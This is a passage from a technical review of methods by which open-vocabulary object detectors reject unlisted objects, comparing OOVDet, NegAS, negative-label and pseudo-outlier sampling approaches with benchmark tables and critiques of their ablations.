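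The covariance may also contain little information about language. It covers 1,024 dimensions, and with 15 listed classes, the prompts alone can't span them all unless there are at least 70 per class. With fewer prompts, the variance in some directions comes only from the added noise and the constant $\beta$. Su and colleagues say they add the noise to keep the matrix from degenerating.

A candidate far from one class may still be close to another. For example, a candidate on the edge of "horse" may lie toward "cow". Su and colleagues also give the product of the densities under all classes, which would account for this, but the ranking they describe seems to use only the class each candidate came from.

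In image classification, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) places synthetic outliers at a calibrated distance from a class, along directions in which that class varies little. This was better than Gaussian sampling at detecting unknowns that resemble known classes. The method works on visual features, so the result may not carry over to prompts.

OOVDet's prompt may still be useful. Su and colleagues keep the text encoder frozen and train the image side, using uncertain regions as stand-ins for unknown objects. If training moves those regions towards the OOV prompt's vector, the vector serves as a fixed target and needn't resemble any real unknown object before training. An arbitrary vector might then work equally well. To test this, Su and colleagues would have to replace the synthesised prompt with a random or learned vector and change nothing else.

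### What the prompt ablations measure

Su and colleagues did not run that comparison. Every row of their ablation, which uses the smaller OOV-VOC benchmark, includes the synthesis step. The first three rows vary the wording of the prompts. The others use the question-and-answer prompts and vary the mask ratio, whose standard value is 0.50.

| Setting | Unseen mAP | OOV average precision | OOV recall | AOSE |
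|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template ("a region of a …") | 17.16% | 3.58% | 54.13% | 2,456 |
| Common prompt variations | 17.86% | 10.15% | 56.15% | 2,450 |
| Question-and-answer prompts | 21.40% | 10.65% | 56.42% | 2,142 |
| Mask ratio 0.25 | 16.95% | 9.67% | 70.66% | 2,487 |
| Mask ratio 0.75 | 19.66% | 7.06% | 55.76% | 2,406 |
| Mask ratio 1.00 | 21.38% | 5.58% | 44.75% | 2,642 |

In the row with one template, each class presumably has a single prompt, so the prompts have no scatter around their centres and the covariance consists entirely of noise and the constant. OOV recall is still 54.1%, only 2.3 points below the full method, so knowing how a class's prompts vary adds little to recall.

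Changing the prompts may contribute more to precision, since the OOV average precision rises from 3.6% to 10.7%. But with a larger image encoder and 640-dimensional text vectors, the same change raised it only from 10.5% to 11.2%, and the number of mislabelled unknowns rose slightly, from 1,669 to 1,695. The larger encoder raised recall from 56.4% to 74.5%, far more than any change of wording did.

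The question-and-answer prompts help more clearly with unseen classes, raising mAP by about four points with either encoder. Better descriptions of the listed classes would explain this gain even if the OOV vector contributed nothing.

The mask ratio changes the balance between missing unknown objects and giving them known labels. At 0.25, the detector finds 70.7% of the unknown objects, 14 points more than at the chosen setting of 0.50, but it also gives known labels to 345 more of them and detects unseen classes less well. Recall and mislabelling can both rise if the detector ignores fewer objects. A user who is mainly worried about missed obstacles might prefer 0.25.

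Su and colleagues don't say whether a ratio of 1.00 keeps or removes all the noise. If it removes the noise, the last row is the closest thing to a control, and its recall of 44.8% is about the same as the RegionCLIP baseline's 45.1%. If it keeps all the noise, the row shows that too much noise does harm.

### Negative labels from a language model

*NegAS* returns to using real words as negative prompts. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model, such as GPT-4o, for the names of things that look like the known classes but differ in meaning. The model produced more than 200 candidates for the VOC classes and more than 300 for the driving classes of BDD100K. Two filters reduce each list to 20 names.

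The first filter keeps candidates that visually resemble known objects. It compares the CLIP text vector of each candidate with the average CLIP image vector of each known class and requires a similarity above 0.5. Raw CLIP cosine similarities between text and images are usually much lower, so the threshold presumably applies to a rescaled similarity. The second filter compares candidate names with known class names and keeps the candidates least similar to their closest known class. For example, it drops "school bus" because that name is too close to "bus".

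Zhang and colleagues use the 20 names in two places, the first of which is training. YOLO-World strengthens the image features at locations that match a listed name. NegAS adds a second pass that uses the negative names instead, so locations that look like a doll or a branch stand out. The detector scores these strengthened features against the known classes, and the loss counts only locations outside all annotated boxes, where the correct score for every known class is zero. As in ordinary prompt tuning, only the learned words around the class names change. This trains the prompt for "car" not to match car-like background, and the negative names themselves never appear as answers.

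The second place is the score at test time. It is the best sigmoid score of a known class minus the best sigmoid score of a negative label:

$$\text{NegS}=\max_{j} s_j^{\text{known}}-\max_{k} s_k^{\text{neg}}$$

Suppose a real car scores 0.80 for "car" and 0.10 for its highest-scoring negative prompt. Subtracting gives 0.70. A dog scores 0.45 for "car" and 0.40 for "goat", which gives 0.05. A threshold between these two results rejects the dog, even though "car" scored higher than "goat". An approximate name is enough because the negative only has to score close to "car", whereas in the softmax example it had to score higher. However, a small, distant car that scores 0.15 for "car" and 0.12 for a negative gets only 0.03, so any threshold that rejects the dog also rejects this car.

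Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. All versions in the table include prompt tuning on the known classes, and the figures are FPR95.

| Known classes | Version | Unknowns from COCO | Unknowns from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Prompt tuning only | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| VOC | With the negative score | 11.4% | 33.3% |
| VOC | With the background training | 11.8% | 41.8% |
| VOC | With both | 9.9% | 23.3% |
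| BDD100K | Prompt tuning only | 47.0% | 15.1% |
| BDD100K | With the negative score | 43.6% | 12.2% |
| BDD100K | With the background training | 25.3% | 7.2% |
| BDD100K | With both | 21.9% | 3.6% |

The training and the score each helped in all four tests. With the driving classes, the training accounted for most of the improvement. When the unknowns came from COCO, it cut FPR95 by 21.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the score, though much of this gain made up for damage done by prompt tuning. With VOC and OpenImages, the score helped more, and combining the two improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains.

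The clearest evidence that the negative names themselves help comes from YOLO-World without further training, where changing only the score cut FPR95 from 21.3% to 13.5% on unknowns from COCO and from 48.8% to 38.8% on those from OpenImages. The full method also helped in Grounding DINO, where FPR95 with VOC as the known classes fell from 11.7% to 7.2% and from 33.4% to 24.3%. There, Zhang and colleagues use the negative names only for the score at test time and keep them out of the fusion layers, so the names can't affect where boxes appear.

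NegAS can lower the score of a dog that YOLO-World has labelled "car", but FPR95 doesn't show how many unknown objects the detector ignores.

### Which names are on the negative list?

A negative label can absorb only objects it resembles. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the name of each unknown class and its nearest negative label, with VOC as the known classes. The average was 0.65 for unknowns from COCO and 0.40 for unknowns from OpenImages. FPR95 was much higher on OpenImages, which fits this explanation, although two datasets are too few to establish it.

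The source of the names also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 20 names from the language model with 20 from a large lexical database, FPR95 on OpenImages rose from 23.3% to 42.4%. A single negative label, "object", gave 45.3%, hardly better than the 47.0% of prompt tuning alone, as expected given that generic words receive low scores. The advantage of the language model's names was much smaller when the number of names was not 20.

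The language model may succeed partly because its list overlaps with the benchmark. Its instructions specify names that are "diverse and commonly seen in the real world", and the unknowns in COCO are everyday objects. If "bear" is on the negative list, a bear in a test image is no longer truly outside the vocabulary. This overlap is legitimate in practice, but it may make the method look better at handling unanticipated objects than it is.

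The best measurement of this limit comes from image classification. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. The pictures cover 522 unlisted classes. Annotators originally mislabelled them, in one case mistaking a small fish called a Denison barb for an electric ray, so they are hard to tell from pictures of the listed classes.

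Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models with different negative lists. For most of the lists they scored each picture by the share of its total similarity that falls on known names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} e^{h\cdot t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{h\cdot t_c/\tau}+\sum_{m} e^{h\cdot \hat t_m/\tau}}$$

Here $h$ is the picture's vector, $t_c$ are the vectors of the known names, $\hat t_m$ are those of the negative names, and $\tau$ is 0.01. This score adds up the contributions of all negative names, while NegAS counts only the strongest one. The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight models.

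| Negative vocabulary | Number of names | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet entries far from all known names | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Plausible outliers from a language model | 500 | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class from a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| WordNet entries and close relatives | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The true names of the unknown classes | 522 | 13.8% |

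With the best list of negative prompts that a user could actually build, the models still accept 58.6% of the unknown pictures. Using the unknown objects' true names cuts this to 13.8%. The models' vectors therefore contain enough information to separate most of these pictures from the known classes, and the main obstacle is that the names are missing.

Some of the gap also arises because the true names form a short list in which every entry is useful. The same 522 names mixed with 100,000 others would do worse, because some of the others would match pictures of known classes and force the threshold down. Rozumnyi and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked the language model for more relatives. FPR95 levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% with all of them, about 74 per class.

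*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) found a more severe version of the same problem. A classifier given a large raw list of outlier labels could reject most pictures of known classes, partly because some labels meant nearly the same as a known class. The proposed remedy groups the labels into clusters, represents each cluster by its centre, and drops any cluster too close to a known name. This shortens the list and makes it less likely to cause rejections of known classes, but a cluster centre matches any particular object less exactly.

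No single list was best on every dataset. For pictures of plants that are nothing like the ImageNet classes, WordNet entries gave a much lower FPR95 (1.2%) than close relatives did (40.4%), but close relatives did better on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures. A list of close relatives covers few things that look unlike every known class, while WordNet entries chosen for their distance from the known classes cover few things that resemble one. Combining both lists gave the best average FPR95 over the 13 other datasets in the comparison, 46.8%, only slightly better than the 47.2% for WordNet entries alone.

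These tests used whole images, so they don't cover drawing boxes around objects. We also can't infer from them how large the gap would be for a driving detector with three listed classes, where most unknown objects look less like the known ones. Someone using such a detector knows something about the setting and can list likely obstacles. But the list will omit the objects nobody expected, which may matter most for safety.

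### Negatives without names

Some methods learn negative prompts from pictures of the known classes, so they don't need names for unknown objects. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), replace the words around a class name with learned vectors to represent something contrary to the class. A picture of a known class should match its positive prompt, while a picture of an unknown class should match one of the negative prompts better. An extra loss keeps each negative prompt from moving too far from its positive prompt, because a negative prompt far from every class would never match the difficult cases. They trained with 16 pictures per class.

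The learned vectors don't depend on a particular class name, so the user can put a new name in the middle and get negative prompts for a class that has no training pictures. In one setting, Li and colleagues trained on only 10% of the known classes and used the resulting prompts for all of them. CLIPN, an earlier method with the same goal, trains a second text encoder for the word "no", which required a large additional dataset. Both methods classify whole images, and neither is trained on unknown objects. Their negative prompts mark the edge of each known class, so they rely on unknown pictures falling just beyond it.

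The other way to do without names is to show the detector an example. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *T-Rex-Omni*, built a detector that takes pictures instead of text as prompts. A user who wants muffins draws a box around a muffin, and can draw another around a chihuahua as a negative, because the two look alike. The detector computes the score of a region as

$$p=\sigma\left(S_P-\beta\max_{k}S_{N,k}\right)$$

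where $S_P$ is its similarity to the positive example, $S_{N,k}$ its similarity to the $k$-th negative example and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. This resembles the NegAS score, except that the subtraction takes place inside the sigmoid and the weight $\beta$ limits the influence of the negatives. The best weight was about 0.3. Accuracy declined from 0.5 upwards, because strong suppression also removes correct detections.

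Without any further training, the subtraction raised AP on COCO from 38.8 to 41.8 and on a part of LVIS from 37.4 to 40.6. These gains are substantial, but they aren't evidence that the detector rejects unlisted objects better. In the benchmark tests, Zhou and colleagues made the negatives automatically by strongly shifting or resizing the box around the positive example, so a negative for "muffin" was a badly placed box near a muffin rather than a picture of another object. Subtracting such negatives may mainly make the detector favor well-placed boxes. Zhou and colleagues show the user-supplied chihuahua negative only in an example image, where it removed all the false muffin detections.

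## Can regions of the training images stand in for unknown objects?

A negative prompt only helps if the detector matches unknown objects to it. A real word such as "goat" already matches some pictures, because CLIP learned it from captions. CLIP never learned a synthesised vector like OOVDet's, so the detector has to learn from image regions which ones should match it. If "OOV" is never the correct label in training, training pushes every region away from its vector, and the detector will rarely choose it.

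*Boosting Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection via Prompt Learning and Robust Decision Boundary* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested CED-FOOD, a predecessor of OOVDet that also builds on RegionCLIP. CED-FOOD was trained on ten PASCAL VOC classes with full labels and five more with only a few examples, and the last five classes served as unknowns. Without stand-ins for unknown objects, it recognised none of the unknown objects as unknown and gave known labels to 2,314. With stand-ins, it recognised 79.6% and gave known labels to 616, but mAP on the known classes fell from 57.8% to 49.8%.

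Researchers have no labelled pictures of the unknown objects, so they use pseudo-OOV samples instead, which are either regions of the training images or artificial features.

### Where the samples come from

The most common stand-ins for unknown objects are the detector's own region proposals. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) presents OpenDet, a detector that ranks the proposals in each training batch by uncertainty. A proposal counts as uncertain if its highest class probability is low or if its probability is spread over many classes. As stand-ins, OpenDet uses the three most uncertain foreground proposals, which overlap an annotated box, and the three most uncertain background proposals, which don't. An uncertain car is still labeled "car", but an extra loss trains the detector to rank "unknown" above the other wrong classes.

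Background regions are plentiful, and some contain unlabelled objects, but most show road, wall or sky. NegAS uses them only to train the detector not to match known names to background. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) went further and labelled every unmatched prediction in training "not known". It then tested the detector on 15,704 unknown objects. Before the change, the detector had a fitting box for 67.3% of these objects and gave all of those a known label. It called trucks cars in 66% of cases. After the change that share was 0.4%, but the detector still reported only 0.52% of the unknown objects.

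The detector lost the other unknown objects because it keeps only 100 detections per image, and background had higher "not known" scores than real unknown objects did (a median of 0.84 against 0.69). Background scores higher because a wall looks like none of the known classes, while an unknown object such as a zebra looks somewhat like a horse. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking, so that the lowest "not known" scores came first, the detector found 37.6% of the unknown objects. Adding a separate score for how well a box fits an object raised this to 43.5%. A detector can therefore learn from background regions that something isn't a car, but it needs another signal to tell whether that thing is an object.

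*VOS* trains the detector to separate real known objects from artificial feature vectors that it samples, so it doesn't need image regions to stand in for unknown objects. It also doesn't need a separate dataset of real outliers, which some earlier methods trained on and which someone had to collect and check for known classes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which restates the method, reports that VOS lowered the FPR95 of object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method.

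FPR95 excludes objects that get no box, and VOS does worse when the measure counts these misses. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects published average precision results for unknown objects on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Plain Faster R-CNN | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 35.3% | 16.0% |
| Vehicles | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| Bird species | 24.2% | 8.7% |
| Traffic signs | 3.1% | 4.7% |

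An artificial vector has no position in an image, so it can't help a detector learn to locate objects. But this doesn't explain why VOS did worse than the plain detector on three of the four benchmarks.

### How OOVDet selects uncertain regions

Su and colleagues also use three foreground proposals and an equal number of background ones, but they measure uncertainty with gradients. A gradient shows how much an output would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. The numbers here are those of an intermediate layer, which has $C$ channels, each a grid of values for different positions in the region. The procedure for each proposal has five steps:

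1. **Compute the gradients.** The output is $S_{\max}$, the proposal's highest similarity with any class, and the gradients show how it depends on each number in the layer.
2. **Turn the magnitudes into shares.** Each channel's share is the size of its gradient divided by the total over all channels:

$$x_c=\frac{\left|\partial S_{\max}/\partial Z_c\right|}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left|\partial S_{\max}/\partial Z_k\right|}$$

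3. **Count the positive gradients.** The count $\alpha_c$ is the number of positions in channel $c$ where the gradient is above zero.
4. **Compute the uncertainty.** A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. The counts serve as its parameters, known as concentrations, and the uncertainty is the negative logarithm of its density at $x$:

$$\mathcal{U}=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}(\alpha_c-1)\log x_c+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\log\Gamma\left(\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c\right)$$

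For a positive whole number $k$, the gamma function $\Gamma(k)$ equals $(k-1)!$. The three foreground proposals with the highest uncertainty become pseudo-OOV samples.

Suppose a layer has three channels and two proposals both have the counts $\alpha=(5,2,2)$. The gamma terms are then $\log 24-\log 40{,}320\approx-7.43$ for both proposals, and only their shares differ.

| Proposal | Shares $x$ | First term | Uncertainty |
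|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 5.26 | −2.16 |
| B | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 8.56 | 1.13 |

Proposal A has most of its gradient in the first channel, which also has the most positive gradients, so its uncertainty is low. (The uncertainty can be negative because a density can be greater than 1.) Proposal B has most of its gradient in a channel with few positive gradients, so OOVDet would select B.

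### What the uncertainty score measures

A density usually shows how unusual an observation is compared with other data, such as the gradients of many known objects. Here, the shares and the counts both come from the gradients of the same proposal, so the score measures whether the channels with the largest gradients also have the most positive gradients. It's not obvious why this should hold for a car and fail for a dog, and Su and colleagues don't compare the scores of known and unknown objects. Wu and colleagues made that comparison for CED-FOOD, which uses a simpler gradient measure, and found higher values for unknown classes.

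The score also depends on the total number of positive gradients. If the counts in the example were ten times as large, (50, 20, 20), with the same shares, proposal A would score −4.2 and proposal B 28.7. B's score would be far more extreme even though its mismatch is proportionally the same. Two proposals can therefore rank differently just because one has more positive gradients.

The formula also leaves the density undefined when a channel has no positive gradients, because the channel's count is then zero and $\Gamma(0)$ is infinite. This could easily happen, since a channel may lower the similarity at every position. The code presumably adds a small constant, but the paper doesn't mention one.

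A more practical concern is that the selected foreground regions probably show known objects that are difficult for the detector, such as a car behind a tree or a bus half cut off by its box. OOVDet weights each foreground sample by the probability of its ground-truth class, so the sample must have one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such samples mix known and unknown features and can't match the real distribution of unknown objects. Consistent with this concern, Han and colleagues report that OpenDet has the side effect of labeling some poorly placed boxes around known objects as unknown at test time.

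Difficult views of known objects may still be useful. Tang and colleagues changed OpenDet's selection to rank well-placed boxes with confident known labels lower, and gave more weight to boxes that only partly overlap an object (IoU between 0.3 and 0.6). On the bird benchmark, this raised average precision for unknown species from 27.0% to 35.3%, while precision for known species barely changed. But an unknown bird resembles a known bird much more than a fallen branch resembles a car, so such samples may help less in road scenes.

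### How much the choice of regions matters

Su and colleagues varied the number of foreground samples and the ratio of foreground to background on OOV-VOC:

| Foreground samples | Foreground to background | mAP, all listed classes | mAP, unseen classes | OOV recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | 57.77% | 21.29% | 42.10% |
| 3 (standard) | 1:1 | 58.70% | 21.40% | 56.42% |
| 5 | 1:1 | 58.64% | 16.85% | 71.70% |
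| 10 | 1:1 | 55.46% | 19.56% | 53.58% |
| 3 | 1:2 | 57.49% | 15.22% | 71.44% |
| 3 | 1:3 | 57.15% | 20.43% | 57.96% |

Moving from three samples to five raises OOV recall by 15 points but lowers unseen mAP by 4.6. With ten samples, however, recall is lower than with three, which contradicts the rise described in the text. Doubling the share of background has a similar effect to moving from three samples to five, but tripling it returns both figures almost to their starting values. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of this is chance.

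The loss on unseen classes may also be smaller than reported, because the figures in the standard row are inconsistent. With ten seen classes at 79.30% and five unseen ones at 21.40%, the mAP over all 15 should be 60.0%, but the table gives 58.70%. The same calculation matches the reported overall mAP for RegionCLIP and most other methods. If the overall and seen figures are correct, the unseen figure is about 17.5%. Using five samples would then lower unseen mAP by less than one point and be the better setting for most users. The four-point gain on unseen classes from the question-and-answer prompts, with the smaller encoder, would also disappear.

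These rows don't isolate the effect of the gradient score, since all of them use it. The nearest comparison is with the rival methods in the main results. Su and colleagues built eight of them by combining RegionCLIP with another rule for choosing samples and OpenDet's approach to training on them. Their OOV recall ranged from 35.9% to 47.7%, against 56.4% for OOVDet, but OOVDet also differs in its OOV prompt and loss.

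Two earlier studies did change only the selection rule. Han and colleagues trained OpenDet on the 20 VOC classes and tested it on images that also contain 20 other classes from COCO:

| Samples | Unknown average precision | AOSE | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 15.58% | 13,065 | 56.99% |
| Highest entropy | 15.46% | 11,514 | 58.27% |
| Lowest top probability (standard) | 14.93% | 11,286 | 58.75% |
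| Lowest top probability, foreground only | 13.49% | 12,230 | 56.53% |
| All foreground, equal background | 13.89% | 11,779 | 56.55% |

Random proposals gave the best average precision for unknown objects. Choosing uncertain proposals instead reduced the number of mislabelled unknowns by 12% to 14% and improved detection of the known classes.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared four selection rules in CED-FOOD. Unknown recall stayed between 78.8% and 79.9%, but their own gradient rule left 460 unknowns mislabelled, compared with 884 to 949 for the other three. In both studies, the detector needed stand-ins to report unknown objects at all, but the selection rule mainly affected how many of those objects got known labels. The Dirichlet score therefore probably explains little of OOVDet's gain in recall.

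### Samples from a generic "object" query

A vision-language detector can also search its training images for unlabelled objects. In YOLO-UniOW, Liu and colleagues do this with the "object" vector, which they tuned for three epochs on the large pretraining datasets, counting every labelled box as an object. They then use its detections as training examples for the "unknown" vector, or wildcard.

The detector runs on the new task's training images and keeps a prediction if "object" scores higher than every known class, that score is above 0.01, and the box has an IoU below 0.5 with every annotated known object. The "object" score becomes the target for "unknown". If an unlabelled dog scores 0.60 as an object, training moves its "unknown" score towards 0.60. Because the target varies with the "object" score, a doubtful region has less influence than a clear one.

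Liu and colleagues compared YOLO-UniOW, with wildcard training, to a conventional detector trained on real labels for the unknown objects. YOLO-UniOW's unknown recall was higher in the first stage of the benchmark (80.6% against 61.5%) and slightly lower in the next two (80.8% against 84.2%, and 79.9% against 83.9%). On driving scenes, however, it found only 37.5% of the unknown objects in the first stage, while two earlier open-world detectors found 0.5% and 1.4%.

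Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OV-DQUO*, use unlabelled objects for another purpose, to detect new classes that the user names. They found that a detector trained on a set of base classes gives low confidence to other objects. In their example, the detector's confidence was 0.75 for a person and 0.25 for an umbrella, although CLIP gave both 0.99. When they adjusted the confidence of each box according to its real overlap with an object, mAP on the new classes rose from 41.5% to 59.1%. The detector had already drawn many good boxes around new objects but had scored them too low.

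OV-DQUO trains a separate detector on the base classes and uses it to search the same training images for other objects. It weights each region found by how likely it is to contain a real object. To estimate this, it measures how badly a small network reconstructs the region, since plain background is easy to reconstruct. The main detector then learns to match these regions with the text "a photo of an object". This training alone raised average precision on new classes from 41.7% to 43.3%, and the full method reached 45.6%.

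More samples did not always help here either. In a version without one of the method's components, a second round of the search raised average precision on new classes from 44.0% to 45.0%, but a third round lowered it to 44.8%. The third round found more real objects but also added more false ones. Removing the weights from the two-round version lowered average precision by 2.0 points.

OV-DQUO shows a risk in OOVDet's approach, although it doesn't measure rejection. If a training image contains an unlabelled umbrella, OV-DQUO trains the detector to give it a confident box, which helps if the user later asks for umbrellas. If OOVDet selects the same region, it trains the detector to call the umbrella OOV, which is wrong if "umbrella" is one of the unseen classes on the list.

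### Unlabelled objects in the training images

Training images can contain unlabelled OOV objects, although Su and colleagues justify their sampling on the grounds that no real OOV images are available during training. YOLO-UniOW and OV-DQUO explicitly rely on these unlabelled objects. If OOVDet's samples included them too, the claim that it rejects unknown classes without examples would be weaker.

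Han and colleagues define the task so that unknown objects do appear in the training images, without labels. In their appendix, however, they criticise benchmarks that remove only the labels, and say that unknown objects should not appear in training at all. They therefore train on one dataset and take the unknown classes from another. This makes unknown objects less likely to appear in the training images, but an image labelled for 20 classes can still contain an unlabelled cup or book.

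OOV-VOC has a more direct problem, because its seen, unseen and OOV classes all come from the same dataset. Wu and colleagues use the same 10-5-5 division and plot the gradients of known, background and unknown classes on VOC's training and validation images, so those images must contain objects of the unknown classes. Su and colleagues don't say that they removed images containing these objects from OOVDet's training set.

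The effect depends on the object's class and on what training does with it. The table uses the traffic light and the dog from the street scene:

| Unlabelled object | Selected as a pseudo-OOV sample | Treated as background |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light (unseen) | The detector learns to reject an object that is on the list | The detector learns to ignore an object that is on the list |
| Dog (OOV) | The detector learns from a real dog with the correct answer | The detector gives dogs fewer false labels but is more likely to ignore them |

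If OOVDet selects real dogs, its recall on dogs shows that it can learn from unlabelled examples. This could be useful in practice, because the method would still need no boxes or names for dogs, and ordinary training images contain many unlabelled objects. But that recall would not be evidence of zero-shot rejection in the stricter sense, and it would probably overestimate recall on an object that appears in none of the training images, such as a fallen branch. If training instead treats the dogs as background, recall on dogs may be an underestimate.

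When Su and colleagues used more samples, OOV recall rose and unseen mAP fell. The selection of unlabelled objects could explain this, since a larger sample would include more dogs and more traffic lights. But the evidence is weak, because the pattern reversed with even more samples and the standard unseen figure may be wrong.

Leakage can be tested directly on OOV-VOC, because VOC has labels for all 20 classes. Su and colleagues could remove every training image that contains an unseen or OOV class, train again, and compare the result with a run on the same number of randomly chosen images. If OOV recall stayed near 56%, leakage would not explain it. The same test would take more work on OOV-COCO. Its seen classes come from VOC, and if its training images do too, objects from the other 60 classes are unlabeled and would have to be found first.

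## Does pushing unknowns into low-density regions give a better boundary?

Pseudo-OOV samples train a detector to reject certain training regions, but it will later encounter objects that resemble none of them. To handle such objects, Su and colleagues add a term to OOVDet's training loss that penalises pseudo-OOV samples for lying too close to clusters of known-class features. They assume that these clusters are dense and that unknown objects fall in the sparse space between them.

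OpenDet relies on the same assumption, which Han and colleagues described in 2022 as a consensus. The assumption concerns a detector's features, so it may hold for some detectors but not others.

### Where the clusters come from

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) explains the clusters by neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. The features of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from the centre of all the features, approaches $-1/(C-1)$, so the averages of three classes would end up 120 degrees apart.

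OOVDet has less freedom than such a classifier because its class-name vectors are frozen. Training can pull the features of horses towards the "horse" vector, but it can't move that vector away from the "cow" vector.

Neural collapse also does not describe where unknown objects fall in feature space. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier evidence that nearly collapsed features make unknowns harder to separate, and that scaling all features to the same length only partly helps.

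### Near and far unknowns

A zebra is a near unknown for a detector trained to recognize horses. Han and colleagues give the example of a Faster R-CNN that confidently labels a zebra "horse" after training on PASCAL VOC, which has no zebra class. A detector can tell horses from cows and dogs by the shape of the head and body, which zebras share with horses, without registering stripes. If it ignores stripes, the zebra's features land among those of horses.

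*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. An unknown object with the same features as a known one also has the same density and the same distance to every class centre, so no density threshold can separate the two. Regularising the feature space removed the overlap in the paper's example.

A fallen branch is a far unknown. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that methods based on feature distance detect far unknowns easily but do worse on near ones.

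However, even far unknowns don't always have unusual features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves this for an idealised model whose training images all come from one domain. If the model trains only on photographs, knowing whether an image is a photograph or a drawing never helps it predict the label, so it discards that information if it keeps only what it needs for the labels. The proof assumes that domain and class features are independent. It applies less directly to RegionCLIP, which was pretrained on a much broader range of web images, than to a model trained only on a narrow dataset.

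Montoya and colleagues found that far unknowns also often get no box, and a density test can't flag an object that has no region features. The assumption is therefore most plausible for objects the detector often misses and least plausible for the similar objects it tends to mislabel.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that a distance test measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input belongs to an unknown class. A known object, such as an overturned car, may have unusual features, and an unknown one, such as a zebra, may have ordinary features. The best way to measure distance also depends on the unknown objects, which aren't available in training.

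In OOVDet's task, an unseen class such as traffic light has no training boxes, so no cluster of labelled examples forms. The detector therefore can't use low density to tell a traffic light from a dog, and has to rely on how well the region matches the class name. Pushing pseudo-OOV samples into sparse regions may even push them towards where unseen classes lie.

### How OOVDet's constraint works

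OOVDet keeps a bank of features from known objects and estimates how densely they surround a pseudo-OOV sample. The method is Gaussian kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each stored feature and averages the heights of the curves at the sample's position. For a sample with features $f$ and $N$ stored features $f_n$ in $d$ dimensions, the density is

$$\hat p(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\|f-f_n\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

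The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the curves. Suppose the bank holds one horse feature, with a zebra at a distance of 0.4 from it and a branch at 1.2. The table gives the density at each position as a share of the density at the horse.

| Bandwidth | Zebra | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The estimated density around the branch is almost zero with the narrow curve, but about a third of that at the cluster's centre with the wide one. The wide curve also makes the zebra hardly distinguishable from the horse.

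The constraint compares the logarithm of the density with a threshold $\delta$ and applies a hinge penalty:

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\hat p(f)-\delta\right)$$

The penalty is zero for a sample below the threshold and grows with the log density above it, so training moves the features of samples above the threshold away from the known features.

A factor of $p(1-p)^{\alpha}$, the same form as in OpenDet, then weights each foreground sample, where $p$ is the probability the detector gives to the sample's true class. With $\alpha=1$, the weight is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 for a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. The detector therefore learns most from samples it is unsure about and little from clear views of known objects. Background samples have a separate term in the loss because they have no true object class.

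### What happens when the bandwidth changes

Su and colleagues trained OOVDet with ten bandwidths on OOV-VOC:

| Bandwidth | OOV recall | mAP, unseen classes | mAP, all listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.25% | 19.65% | 57.10% |
| 0.2 | 2.77% | 5.31% | 54.19% |
| 0.3 | 0.32% | 10.09% | 56.14% |
| 0.4 | 4.96% | 10.37% | 56.20% |
| 0.5 | 7.93% | 15.51% | 57.71% |
| 0.6 | 26.82% | 20.01% | 57.82% |
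| 0.7 | 54.42% | 19.51% | 58.44% |
| 0.8 (standard) | 56.42% | 21.40% | 58.70% |
| 0.9 | 73.31% | 18.29% | 58.04% |
| 1.0 | 70.54% | 15.22% | 57.35% |

As the bandwidth varies, OOV recall ranges from almost nothing to 73%, while mAP on the 15 listed classes stays between 54% and 59%. Unseen mAP changes much more than this, but ten of the listed classes are seen, and the published figures imply that mAP on those ten stayed between about 76% and 79%. The bandwidth therefore mainly affects the classes without training boxes, both unseen and OOV.

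Su and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.8 as the best compromise, explaining that a small bandwidth destabilises the density estimate and a large one smooths it too much. This doesn't explain why recall is 69% at 0.1, the smallest bandwidth. It also isn't clear that 0.8 is the best choice, since 0.9 raises recall by 17 points and lowers overall mAP by only 0.7. Using 0.9 also appears to lower unseen mAP by three points, but the 21.40% reported for 0.8 conflicts with the other results for the standard setting. If the true value is about 17.5%, then 0.9 is better on unseen classes too.

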